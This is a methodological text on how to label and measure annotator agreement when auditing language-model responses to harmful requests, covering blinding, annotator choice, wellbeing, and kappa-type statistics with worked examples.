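A trace could have biased the judges by mentioning the profit objective or by making it seem reasonable to dismiss the warning. Financial arguments for dismissing the risk appeared in 36% of traces with the profit instruction and 24% of traces without it.

With the traces visible, the profit instruction raised the share of dismissive answers by 6.8 percentage points. When So had all 3,600 trials scored again with the traces hidden, the increase was 6.7 points. The two rounds gave the same label in 94% of trials, and the roughly 200 changes almost cancelled out between conditions. Across the 72 combinations of model, document and instruction, the two sets of results correlated at 0.991.

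This is good evidence that the traces didn't create the effect. It doesn't show that the judges were blind to the condition, because each answer also contained a written rationale that could have mentioned profit. The judges were also automated. Two people labelled a separate sample of 100 answers, and the judges agreed with each person at least as well as the two people agreed with each other, but So didn't compare human labels with and without the traces. A persuasive trace might influence a tired human annotator more than it influenced these judges.

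## Independent labelling by two annotators

The research group now gives each of its two annotators a blinded file and sets rules to ensure that each of them decides alone.

### Rules for independence

- Each annotator works in a separate file that the other can't open. Hiding columns in a shared spreadsheet isn't enough, because anyone can unhide them.
- The annotators don't discuss any response, even to complain about it. A remark about "that endless story with the bank" tells a colleague which response someone found hard.
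- Neither annotator sees earlier labels for the same responses, including labels from a previous audit of the benchmark.
- Questions about the guide go to one person in writing, who sends the question and the answer to both annotators.

Because the group has frozen its guide, an answer to an annotator's question may cite or restate a rule but can't add one. The question should also be general, such as "Does a half-finished program count?" A specific question like "Is the keylogger that never saves its log harmful?" reveals to the other annotator which response caused doubt.

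The ban on pasting requests into a public chatbot protects independence as well as blinding. If both annotators asked the same chatbot for advice, its mistakes would end up in both files.

### Who should annotate

| | Knowledge | Stake in the result | Hazardous material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the study | Know the guide and benchmark well | High | Already have it |
| Outside annotators | Learn the guide in training | Low | Can work on the group's computers |
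| Crowd workers | Varies and is hard to check | Low, though payment per item rewards haste | Hard to control on their own computers |
| Subject experts | Can tell a working method from nonsense | Usually low | May already handle similar material |

Someone who has spent days on a jailbreak may want it to succeed. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 people write 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and did not let anyone rate responses to their own prompts. By the same reasoning, whoever wrote the research group's system prompt shouldn't annotate. Other authors can annotate if they remain blinded, but trained outsiders are safer.

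The choice of annotators can change the result a lot. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Trust-and-safety staff and the majority of a large crowd disagreed on 34% of them. Only the staff called the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. The staff's unsafe rate was therefore 26 percentage points higher, far more than the 2.7-point sampling margin on the research group's estimate. The staff were not necessarily right, because they write rating guidelines for a living and may have applied policies that the crowd had never learned.

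Trust-and-safety staff know content policy, but they can't necessarily tell whether a chemical synthesis would work. A chemistry or biology response needs a scientist to label it when the label depends on whether the technical content is real. Anyone can label a plain refusal, but a confident list of reagents could be a working method, a harmless reaction or an invention. A layperson may mistake an invented method for a real one. It is more worrying that they may dismiss a short answer as vague when it contains the one detail that is hard to find.

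Annotators may not notice when they lack the expertise to label a response, so experts should label every response to a hazardous chemistry or biology request. The group should identify these requests before anyone starts labelling. If it selected individual responses instead, experts would receive more from the condition without the system prompt, and the two conditions would have different annotators. If the group can find only one expert, it can't measure expert agreement on these responses and should report that.

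### How many annotators

If annotators each mislabel 5% of responses and their mistakes are unrelated, two of them will agree on 90.5% of responses. In this example, an adjudicator who always decides correctly settles disagreements between two annotators, and a majority vote settles disagreements among three.

| Design for 400 responses | Labels | Margin on agreement | Wrong final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
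| One annotator, plus a second on a random 100 | 500 | 5.7 points | About 15 |
| Two annotators on every response | 800 | 2.9 points | About 1 |
| Three annotators on every response | 1,200 | Below 2.9 points | About 3 |

The design with the fewest labels measures agreement reasonably well if the overlap set is a random draw from both strata. But it leaves 300 responses with a single label, and nobody will notice the mistakes among them. If two annotators label every response, about 38 disagreements go to the adjudicator, and the only mistakes missed are on responses that both annotators mislabel. There will be more of these than if the annotators' errors were independent, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the same difficult responses. The research group chooses to have two annotators label every response because half of its audited responses carry a design weight of 16, so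 missed errors among them have a large effect on the estimates.

More annotators help most when researchers want to know how opinions vary. In Van Doren and Ford's study, 17 annotators gave 47,408 ratings to 2,904 responses without seeing which model had answered or whether the prompt had included an image. At that rate, the group's 400 responses would need about 6,500 labels. Van Doren and Ford report strong agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure for any number of annotators) of about 0.80. They work for Appen, which sells annotation, so they have some interest in showing that its annotators agree.

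Reviewing only suspicious labels takes less work than having two people label every response. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* for 11,100 responses to jailbreaks and direct requests. One person and two language-model judges scored each response from 1 to 10. If the highest and lowest scores differed by more than two points, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the models' scores.

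This directs human effort to contested responses, but a human mistake that both models share is never reviewed. The reviewed responses are also harder than average, so agreement on them is a poor guide to agreement on the rest. One of the two models was GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues then tested it against the finished labels, and it had the highest agreement in their main comparison. A wrong human label was more likely to be corrected if it contradicted GPT-4o than if it matched, which may have raised GPT-4o's score.

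### Training on calibration items

Calibration tests how well each annotator applies the guide that the pilot tested. Before opening the audit file, each annotator labels about 20 responses that the group has already labelled, then reads the group's agreed labels and written reasons. Annotators who weren't part of the pilot can use its responses, but those who were need new ones from outside the audit sample that answer different requests.

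Weak annotators can pass a short test. Someone who labels 80% of responses correctly has a 38% chance of getting at least 9 out of 10 right, and a 21% chance of getting at least 18 out of 20. A longer test is better, but reading the mistakes is more useful than counting them. An annotator who mislabels three unrelated responses may have been careless, while one who mislabels three stories has probably misunderstood the rule on fiction.

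Every answer used to train the annotators should cite a rule in the guide. If the answers only reflect one researcher's leanings, both annotators will learn those leanings and agree more often without labelling more accurately.

### Hidden repeats and known answers

Even a well-trained annotator can become careless or change standards halfway through. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, November 2026), an audit of image benchmarks, has a design worth copying to detect this. It examined whether images were labelled correctly, so its findings don't apply to the safety of language models. One volunteer reviewed 450 items, each showing an image with its benchmark label, and marked the label correct, wrong or unclear without seeing any model's output.

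- 400 items were the images under audit.
- 20 were hidden repeats of earlier items, at least 50 places after the first showing.
- 30 were controls with known answers, half with correct labels and half with wrong ones. Two earlier rounds of human labelling agreed on all 30.

The annotator's two answers matched on all 12 repeated items that they decided both times. On the controls, the annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels that they decided. An annotator can make the same mistake twice, so consistent answers are not necessarily accurate.

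The controls also allowed a correction for wrong labels the annotator missed. In one group of images, the annotator found that 41% of the decided labels were wrong. If the annotator missed 4 in 14 wrong labels there too, the true share is 41% divided by 10/14, or about 57%. The interval around this estimate runs from 40% to 90%, mainly because 14 controls are too few to measure the miss rate precisely. Twelve matching repeats are also weak evidence of consistency, since the annotator could still contradict themselves on up to a quarter of such items, by the rule of three.

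The annotator marked 126 of the 450 items (28%) as unclear, which affects the result more than the repeats do. Among the images the annotator decided on from ImageNet-A, a benchmark of difficult photographs, 10% had wrong labels. Across all the ImageNet-A images, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the unclear ones were wrong. With only one annotator, Guo also couldn't tell whether a second person would have found the same items unclear.

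The research group can add the same 20 repeats and 30 controls to each annotator's file. This increases each file from 400 rows to 450, and the total number of labels from 800 to 900. The key file records which rows are extra. The benchmark estimate excludes the controls and uses only each annotator's first label for a repeated response. The group should repeat ordinary responses, because people remember strange ones, and should include some that aren't plain refusals, because almost anyone labels plain refusals consistently.

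Controls, meaning items with a known correct label, are harder to find when annotators judge harmfulness than when they identify dogs in pictures. Researchers can use responses that several experienced people labelled identically under an unambiguous rule. These are easier to label than average, so an annotator's score on them will probably overstate their accuracy on harder cases, such as half-finished emails and fiction.

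### Drift and haste

Drift is a gradual change in how an annotator applies the guide. Random order makes drift easier to detect, because each part of the file should contain a similar share of harmful responses. In the running example, 160 of the 400 audited responses are harmful, so every 100 should include about 40, and usually between 32 and 48. If one annotator finds 41 in the first hundred and 25 in the last, their standard has almost certainly changed. Comparing their labels on early and late controls can show whether the standard has become too lenient or was too strict before.

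If the check happens while the annotators are still working, the group can ask both to reread the guide, without mentioning any response. Asking only one could make that annotator guess at the expected answer. If the check happens after they have finished, a new annotator should relabel the whole file. Relabelling only the suspicious part would hold different responses to different people's standards.

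Unusually short working time is another warning sign. The median time on a DICES conversation was 120 seconds, and Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who often took less than half, a third or a quarter of that. They removed 19 of 123 annotators for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. In a harmful-request benchmark, a plain refusal takes only seconds to read, so the group should compare times on long responses. It should also write the rule for removing an annotator before the work starts, because it could otherwise drop whoever gives the less welcome result.

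### A language model as second annotator

A language model could replace one of the annotators with little loss of quality. The best argument for this is that models can match average human opinion better than most individuals do. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-4 rate the 350 DICES conversations and compared its ratings with those of 112 people. GPT-4's yes-or-no ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating, higher than that of 81% of the individual annotators.

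In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for more recent models. They compared two judges with three people on 80 samples, each scored on 20 safety principles, and report that the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. However, the 1,600 scores come from only 80 samples. Most principles probably don't apply to a given sample, so a lot of the agreement may be that there is no problem.

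But an audit needs a second annotator whose mistakes differ from the judge's, and neither study tested that. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, other judges missed most of the harmful responses that the original judge had passed. If the research group's model annotator also missed most of them, only the one human annotator could catch those. Any response that the human missed too would get two "not harmful" labels, and nobody would review it again.

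GPT-4 also disagreed with people in systematic ways. It rated 27 conversations safe that most people called unsafe, and in 17 of these the user had asked for advice, such as medical or legal advice. It rated another 21 unsafe that most people called safe, and most of these involved biased statements that the chatbot had made or failed to condemn. An annotator with such tendencies shifts the share of responses labelled unsafe for whole topics.

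Testing a model on one set of items may not show how it performs on another. Guo first checked two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on ImageNet pictures that many classifiers had misclassified. Together they found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they found only 1 of the 14 wrong labels the human annotator had identified. The annotator may have been wrong about some of these, but probably not about most.

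Agreement between a person and a model doesn't measure how consistently different people apply the guide. If Karne had used the model judge as the second annotator, for example, the guide would have looked unclear, although two people applied it almost identically. A model is more useful as an extra check after both people have returned their labels. It can flag possible mistakes for the adjudicator, and the group can report the model's labels separately.

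### Whose judgement two people represent

Annotators of different backgrounds judge safety differently on average. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) collected ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. According to an earlier analysis that Movva and colleagues cite, white men were more likely to rate DICES conversations safe, while Latinx and multiracial annotators rated more of them unsafe.

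The most detailed evidence comes from images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity to assess 1,000 images and the prompts that generated them. When a woman and a man rated how harmful they personally found an image, the woman's score was higher with probability 0.55 (0.5 would mean no difference). The figure for Black and white annotators was 0.57.

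Small average differences between groups of annotators can still change a panel's decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated five-person panels rating 450 images chosen for possible bias. Panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators each flagged 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else passed. Earlier annotators had disagreed on the selected images, so the effect would probably be smaller in a random sample.

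*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that such disagreement is often information rather than error, and that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm. An annotator's background may affect their judgement of whether a joke is demeaning, but it has little to do with whether a response contains a working keylogger. The wording of the question matters too. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful *others* would find an image, the gap between women and men fell from 0.55 to 0.52. The research group asks a still narrower question: whether, under a written definition, the response supplies what the user requested.

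For requests about hate or harassment, two annotators are too few to show how opinion is distributed. If a fifth of a population would call a response harmful, there is a 64% chance that two randomly chosen members would both call it harmless. Choosing one man and one woman doesn't solve this, because one person can't represent a whole group. Movva and colleagues found that annotators' agreement with GPT-4 often varied as much within a group of the same race and gender as across all annotators.

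The group should report its annotators' relevant backgrounds, including languages and training, and describe the result as harmful compliance as defined by its annotation guide. If it wants to know whom a response would offend or hurt, it needs many annotators from the affected groups, and it should publish the spread of their answers as well as the majority answer.

### Exposure to disturbing content

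Reading hundreds of harmful responses can distress annotators. The closest evidence comes from content moderators, who review what people post online. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one company, about 80% of those it employed. Of those surveyed, 24.4% had moderate-to-severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Those who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or less often.

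An audit involves less exposure than moderation. Moderators may do the work for years and see videos and images, including child sexual abuse material, while the research group's annotators read text for a few days. The survey also can't show that the content caused the distress, but the link between distress and daily exposure is a good reason to spread the work out. At two minutes per response, 450 rows take 15 hours, which the group could divide into sessions of no more than two hours, at least a day apart.

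Before annotators agree to take part, the group should tell them in writing what kinds of content they will read and let them exclude topics. The DICES consent process warned people that conversations might be offensive and let them withdraw at any time without penalty. Guo sought neither written consent nor an ethics review, because the task involved public images and seemed to pose minimal risk. An audit of harmful responses shouldn't skip either step.

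Annotators need to be able to stop easily, so they should be paid for the time they have worked and shouldn't have to give a reason. The group needs a replacement ready so that nobody feels responsible for finishing. Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the annotator chose to view or skip it, encouraged breaks and pointed to sources of support. A group working with text can do something similar by showing the request first and the response only after the annotator clicks.

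Annotators are harder to support in a blinded audit because they aren't allowed to discuss responses with the only other person reading them. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, describe a similar isolation among moderators and people who test AI systems, many of whom have to keep their work confidential. The group should name someone outside the audit, preferably a counsellor, whom annotators can talk to freely about what they have read.

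That person shouldn't report back to the researchers. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who worried about the confidentiality of their company's wellbeing service had markedly higher distress, although distress may also make people worry more. Moderators who used the service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (the effects of exposure to other people's suffering), but their overall distress was not significantly lower, so counselling doesn't replace the need to limit how much each annotator reads.

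## Measuring agreement before adjudication

Both annotators have returned their files, and the research group has locked them. The group sets aside the controls and the second labels on repeated responses, which leaves two independent labels for each of the 400 audited responses. It then measures how often the two labels match, before anyone discusses a response.

Agreement has to be measured before adjudication, because afterwards each response has a single final label and agreement is 100% however much the annotators disagreed at first. Even a short discussion inflates the figure. In the running example, the annotators gave opposite definite labels to 14 responses. If they settled just those by discussion, agreement would rise from 86.5% to 90%, but the guide would be no clearer.

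Li and colleagues measured agreement before resolving disputes. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, also reports the agreement between its two annotators before they reached a consensus.

Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, gives another reason to keep the original labels. Zhu used a program to detect whether coding models keep following instructions that the user has withdrawn, and checked it against human labels. Its precision was 0.951 against the original labels and 1.000 after adjudication. Zhu treats the first figure as the main result because the rule for settling disagreements closely resembled the program's own test.

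### Cohen's kappa in the running example

The two annotators' labels fall into nine groups:

| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | B: uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 130 | 8 | 12 | 150 |
| A: not harmful | 6 | 210 | 14 | 230 |
| A: uncertain | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 144 | 224 | 32 | 400 |

The labels match on 130 + 210 + 6 = 346 responses, so the observed agreement, P<sub>o</sub>, is 346/400 = 0.865.

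Some of these matches would occur even if nobody read the responses. Annotator A called 37.5% of them harmful and annotator B called 36% harmful. If both had assigned labels at random with those frequencies, they would both have chosen "harmful" for 0.375 × 0.36, or 13.5%, of the responses. Adding the same product for the other two labels gives the agreement expected by chance:

$$P_e = 0.375 \times 0.36 + 0.575 \times 0.56 + 0.05 \times 0.08 = 0.461$$

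Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.865 - 0.461}{1 - 0.461} = 0.75$$

The annotators got three quarters of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. A rough 95% interval is

$$\kappa \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{P_o(1-P_o)/n}}{1-P_e}$$

which gives 0.69 to 0.81 here.

This kappa describes the audit sample. Harmful responses are rarer in the full run, so kappa would probably be lower there. The person with the key file can use the design weights to estimate agreement for the full run.

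### Kappa with and without uncertain items

The labels differ on 54 responses, and on 40 of these one annotator chose "uncertain". If the group leaves out the 46 responses that at least one annotator marked uncertain, 354 remain. The annotators agree on 340 of them (96%), chance agreement is 0.526, and kappa is 0.92.

The group should report both kappas. The kappa of 0.75 covers the whole task, including deciding which responses the guide can't settle, but it doesn't show that the annotators rarely contradicted each other when both gave a definite label.

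The figure of 0.92 shows this, but it leaves out 11.5% of the sample, probably including many of the hardest responses. Annotators could push it close to 1 by marking everything except plain refusals and complete compliance as uncertain. The group should also report how often each annotator used the "uncertain" label (5% for A and 8% for B).

Before the second annotator began, Zhu had planned to calculate the same two figures. Two people labelled 182 programs by whether the withdrawn behaviour was present, only mentioned, or impossible to judge. They agreed on 91.8% of the programs. Kappa was 0.873 with all three labels and 0.984 on the programs where both chose a definite label.

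One annotator labeled 29.7% of the programs "cannot judge", and the other labeled 22.0% that way. Zhu says that in all 15 disagreements, only one annotator chose that label. This can't be quite right, because the second kappa would then be 1. The published figures are consistent with 14 such disagreements and one between two definite labels.

The percentages correspond to about 54 and 40 programs. Because there were 14 disagreements at the boundary, the 40 must all be among the 54. The two people therefore agreed on which programs were hard, but one gave up sooner. A clearer rule on when to use the label could fix this difference.

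In the running example, by contrast, the annotators mostly had doubts about different responses. Of the 46 responses marked uncertain, only 6 got that mark from both annotators. The written reasons may show why. For instance, one annotator may be able to read code while the other can't. An adjudicator will decide these 46 responses and the 14 disputed ones.

### When harmful responses are rare

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on nearly everything. Two invented samples of 400 responses, with only two labels, show how:

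| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators: harmful | 140 | 4 |
| Only A: harmful | 20 | 20 |
| Only B: harmful | 16 | 16 |
| Both: not harmful | 224 | 360 |
| Observed agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52.2% | 89.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.13 |

In the second sample, A called 6% of the responses harmful and B called 5% harmful. Random labels with those frequencies would match 89.6% of the time, mostly because both would be "not harmful". A and B agreed on 91% of the responses, which is barely better than chance.

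*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes skewed labels as common in safety evaluation and therefore reports raw percentage agreement alongside kappa. Li and colleagues compared their judge with the human labels on 77 refusals. Raw agreement was 96.1% for each of five features, such as whether the refusal included a general moral principle, but kappa ranged from 0.552 to 0.917.

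Kappa is uninformative when an annotator gives every response the same label. Observed agreement then equals chance agreement, so kappa is 0 however often the two annotators agree. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things*. The exception is when both annotators give every response the same label. Both agreement figures are then 1, and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

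*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), which scored models for satellite and map data, reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes. The annotators agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first attribute and on all 14 for the second. The kappa for the second attribute should be reported as undefined instead of zero.

#### Two alternatives to kappa

Statisticians have proposed coefficients that stay high in such samples. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that both labels are equally common and that the annotators use them equally often. In the second sample, this means replacing the two kinds of match (4 and 360) with their average, 182, and the two kinds of mismatch (20 and 16) with their average, 18. Each annotator then uses each label 200 times, chance agreement is 0.5, and the formula for kappa becomes

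$$\mathrm{PABAK} = \frac{P_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2P_o - 1 = 0.82$$

The objection to PABAK is that it only rescales the percentage of agreement and, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes, depends on nothing else. PABAK is also 0.82 for the first sample, although the annotators there agreed that 140 responses were harmful, instead of 4.

Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced in 2001, keeps a chance term that depends on the labels but calculates it differently. It assumes that annotators guess on only some responses, and that two guesses between two labels match half the time. Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of responses that the annotators call harmful. Half of that is the chance agreement. In the second sample, p is 0.055, so

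$$P_e = 2p(1-p) = 0.104 \qquad \mathrm{AC1} = \frac{0.91 - 0.104}{1 - 0.104} = 0.90$$

Some evidence favours AC1. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa. This stability is useful when samples are small and labels are skewed.

However, AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls as the labels become more lopsided, even though random labels then match more often. AC1 is therefore higher for the second sample (0.90) than for the first (0.83), although the annotators agreed on far fewer harmful responses in the second. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that with two labels, AC1's estimate of chance agreement can't exceed 0.5 even if some annotators label completely at random.

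Random labels are a good test of the three coefficients. Suppose two people each label a random 5.5% of responses harmful without reading them. They would agree on about 89.6% of responses. Kappa would be 0, but PABAK would be 0.79 and AC1 would be 0.88, close to the second sample's 0.82 and 0.90. Menzner and Leidner make the same objection in general terms. They also cite Vach and Gerke's (2023) view that switching from kappa to AC1 changes the model of chance rather than repairing the same measurement.

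#### Whether a low kappa is misleading

Kappa can be low for a rare label even when annotators are careful. Two annotators who each mislabel 5% of responses independently will agree on 90.5% of them, whatever share is harmful. But kappa is 0.81 if half of the responses are harmful and 0.45 if 5% are. The group should therefore expect a lower kappa in the condition with the system prompt, even if its annotators were equally careful in both conditions.

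But the lower kappa also reflects a real problem, because an annotator's precision, like a judge's, falls when harm is rare. If 5% of responses are harmful, half of each annotator's "harmful" labels are wrong. Auditors who use those labels to count harmful responses need to know this.

This is easier to see when agreement is calculated separately for each label. For "harmful", it is twice the number of responses that both annotators called harmful, divided by the total number of "harmful" labels they gave. In the first sample this is 280 of 316, or 89%. In the second it is 8 of 44, or 18%, while agreement on "not harmful" is 95%. The second result might be acceptable if the aim is mainly to confirm that most responses are safe, but not if it is to count the harmful ones.

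The research group can reasonably use kappa as its main coefficient and report it with the raw percentage agreement, the agreement for each label and the full table of counts. It can add PABAK and AC1 as checks. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, since otherwise researchers can pick the one that gives the best-looking result.

#### A check with 18 rows

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) used PABAK to defend a low kappa in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Their automated judge splits a response into steps, looks up whether each step is correct, works out which steps depend on others and then scores the whole response. Two annotators checked samples of the judge's output to decide whether it had done its work correctly, not whether the responses were harmful.

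The annotators agreed about the dependencies on 83.3% of 18 rows. Kappa was 0.341 and PABAK was 0.666. Wu and colleagues argue that kappa understates the agreement because the program was usually right, and they cite the higher PABAK as confirmation.

The first point is partly true, but PABAK can't confirm it, because PABAK is 2 × 0.833 − 1 and so contains no information beyond the 83.3%.

Only one table of the two annotators' decisions fits the published figures. Both accepted 14 outputs, both rejected 1, and they disagreed on 3. The same annotator rejected all 3, so that annotator found four errors and the other found one. This one-sided disagreement is a reason to ask whether the two understood the task in the same way.

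With 18 rows, kappa is also very uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval from below zero to above 0.8. In a later, more informative audit, three annotators reviewed 63 responses. Pairwise agreement was 76.5% on the dependency check, measured on the 41 outputs with usable dependencies, compared with 84.4% on splitting responses into steps and 93.6% on the final score. Wu and colleagues conclude that the dependency check is the least consistent part of their judge, as the low kappa had suggested.

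### Coefficients for other designs

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who both label every response with unordered labels. Other audits need other coefficients.

| Coefficient | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators, unordered labels |
| Weighted kappa | Two annotators, ordered labels |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more annotators, unordered labels, the same number of labels for every response |
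| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, ordered or unordered labels, some labels missing |

#### Weighted kappa

If annotators label responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, confusing refusal with full compliance is a worse mistake than confusing it with partial compliance. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, w, which is 0 for a match and 1 for the largest possible disagreement. With O<sub>ij</sub> as the observed share of responses that one annotator puts in level i and the other in level j, and E<sub>ij</sub> as the share expected by chance,

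$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij} E_{ij}}$$

On a three-level scale, a one-level disagreement receives a penalty of 0.5 with linear weights and 0.25 with quadratic weights. These penalties are unrelated to the audit's design weights.

Take 100 responses with these invented labels:

| | B: refusal | B: partial | B: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| A: partial | 4 | 14 | 6 |
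| A: full | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The same labels give an ordinary kappa of 0.66, a linear weighted kappa of 0.76 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.84. A paper that reports only "weighted kappa", without naming the weights, is therefore hard to interpret.

In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, annotators scoring how easy the models were to obtain and run disagreed only about whether a model was at level 2 or level 3. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than ordinary kappa. Quadratic weights can also give a lower figure than linear ones. On one count in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights, perhaps because a few of the disagreements were large.

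Another approach is to merge neighbouring labels. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how models react when a user disputes an answer. Annotators judged whether the model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim, with a kappa of 0.54. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", kappa rose to 0.67. The annotators had less trouble judging whether the model had kept its claim than judging how much the claim had changed.

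The research group shouldn't use weighted kappa for its own labels. Linear weights would raise kappa from 0.75 to 0.82, but only by treating "uncertain" as halfway between "harmful" and "not harmful", which is wrong for responses labeled "uncertain" because they are unreadable.

#### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

With three or more annotators, Fleiss' kappa starts from the share of annotator pairs that agree on each response. If n annotators label response i, and n<sub>ij</sub> of them choose label j, that share is

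$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

When three annotators split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so P<sub>i</sub> is 1/3. The observed agreement is the average of P<sub>i</sub> over all responses.

Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all annotators, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps each annotator's label frequencies separate. For two annotators, the pooled version is called Scott's pi, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives both formulas. The choice matters little if the annotators use each label at similar rates. In the running example, pooling changes chance agreement from 0.4610 to 0.4613, and the coefficient is still 0.75.

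Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. James (2026) recommends it in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, for designs in which not every annotator labels every item. It would suit an audit with five annotators who each label a different part of the sample, as long as their parts overlap. It is less useful with only two annotators, because the calculation excludes any response that one of them skipped, as there is no second label to compare.

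Menzner and Leidner show that, for two annotators and unordered labels, alpha corresponds to the pooled version of kappa, with a small correction for sample size. James incorrectly describes it as equivalent to Cohen's kappa. For the research group's labels, alpha is also 0.75.

### Intervals and sample size

The rough interval of 0.69 to 0.81 treats the 400 responses as independent. It is too narrow if disagreements cluster on particular requests.

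A bootstrap by prompt takes this into account:

1. List the distinct requests in the sample.
2. Draw the same number of requests at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Include all the responses to each drawn request, as many times as the request was drawn.
4. Recalculate observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the kappas.

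Zhu used this method for the study's failure rates, resampling its 67 programming tasks 10,000 times. Each task appeared in several versions with the same wording, so resampling the versions separately would have understated the uncertainty.

Suppose every request in the running example had two responses, and disagreements on the same request had a correlation of 0.3. The design effect would be 1.3, and the interval would widen to about 0.68 to 0.82.

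The bootstrap needs enough requests and enough instances of the rare labels. In the second sample with 91% agreement, only four responses were labeled harmful by both annotators, so kappa in each draw depends heavily on how many times those four are drawn.

#### How many responses to label twice

The number of responses needed depends on how precise the estimate of kappa has to be. Rearranging the rough interval for a margin of m gives

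$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,P_o(1-P_o)}{m^2(1-P_e)^2}$$

With the agreement in the running example, a margin of 0.10 takes about 155 responses. Labelling all 400 twice narrows the margin to 0.06.

Rare labels greatly increase the number of responses needed. For the first sample with 91% agreement, a margin of 0.10 takes about 140 responses. For the second, it takes about 1,000 by the full large-sample formula. The rough formula exaggerates the uncertainty when a label is rare. A group that wants a separate kappa for a well-defended model may not be able to label enough responses, but it can report the counts and the agreement for each label, and give kappa only for the whole sample.

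Some researchers choose a sample size for testing whether kappa exceeds a threshold, instead of for estimating kappa within a set margin. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of doctors who read scans of artificial joints, took its sample size of 59 from a published table, which was meant to give a 90% chance of showing that kappa was above 0.50. Such a test is less demanding than a precise estimate. With the agreement in the running example, 59 responses would leave a margin of about 0.16.

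### Verbal scales

Many papers translate kappa into a word. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977):

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. On their scale, the research group's agreement is "substantial" with the uncertain items and "almost perfect" without them. Of the two samples with 91% agreement, one is rated "almost perfect" and the other "slight".

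Landis and Koch's labels for kappa values, such as "fair" and "substantial", are even less meaningful for other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable, so the scale doesn't suit AC1. Wu and colleagues call their PABAK of 0.666 "substantial", but the kappa from the same 18 rows is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

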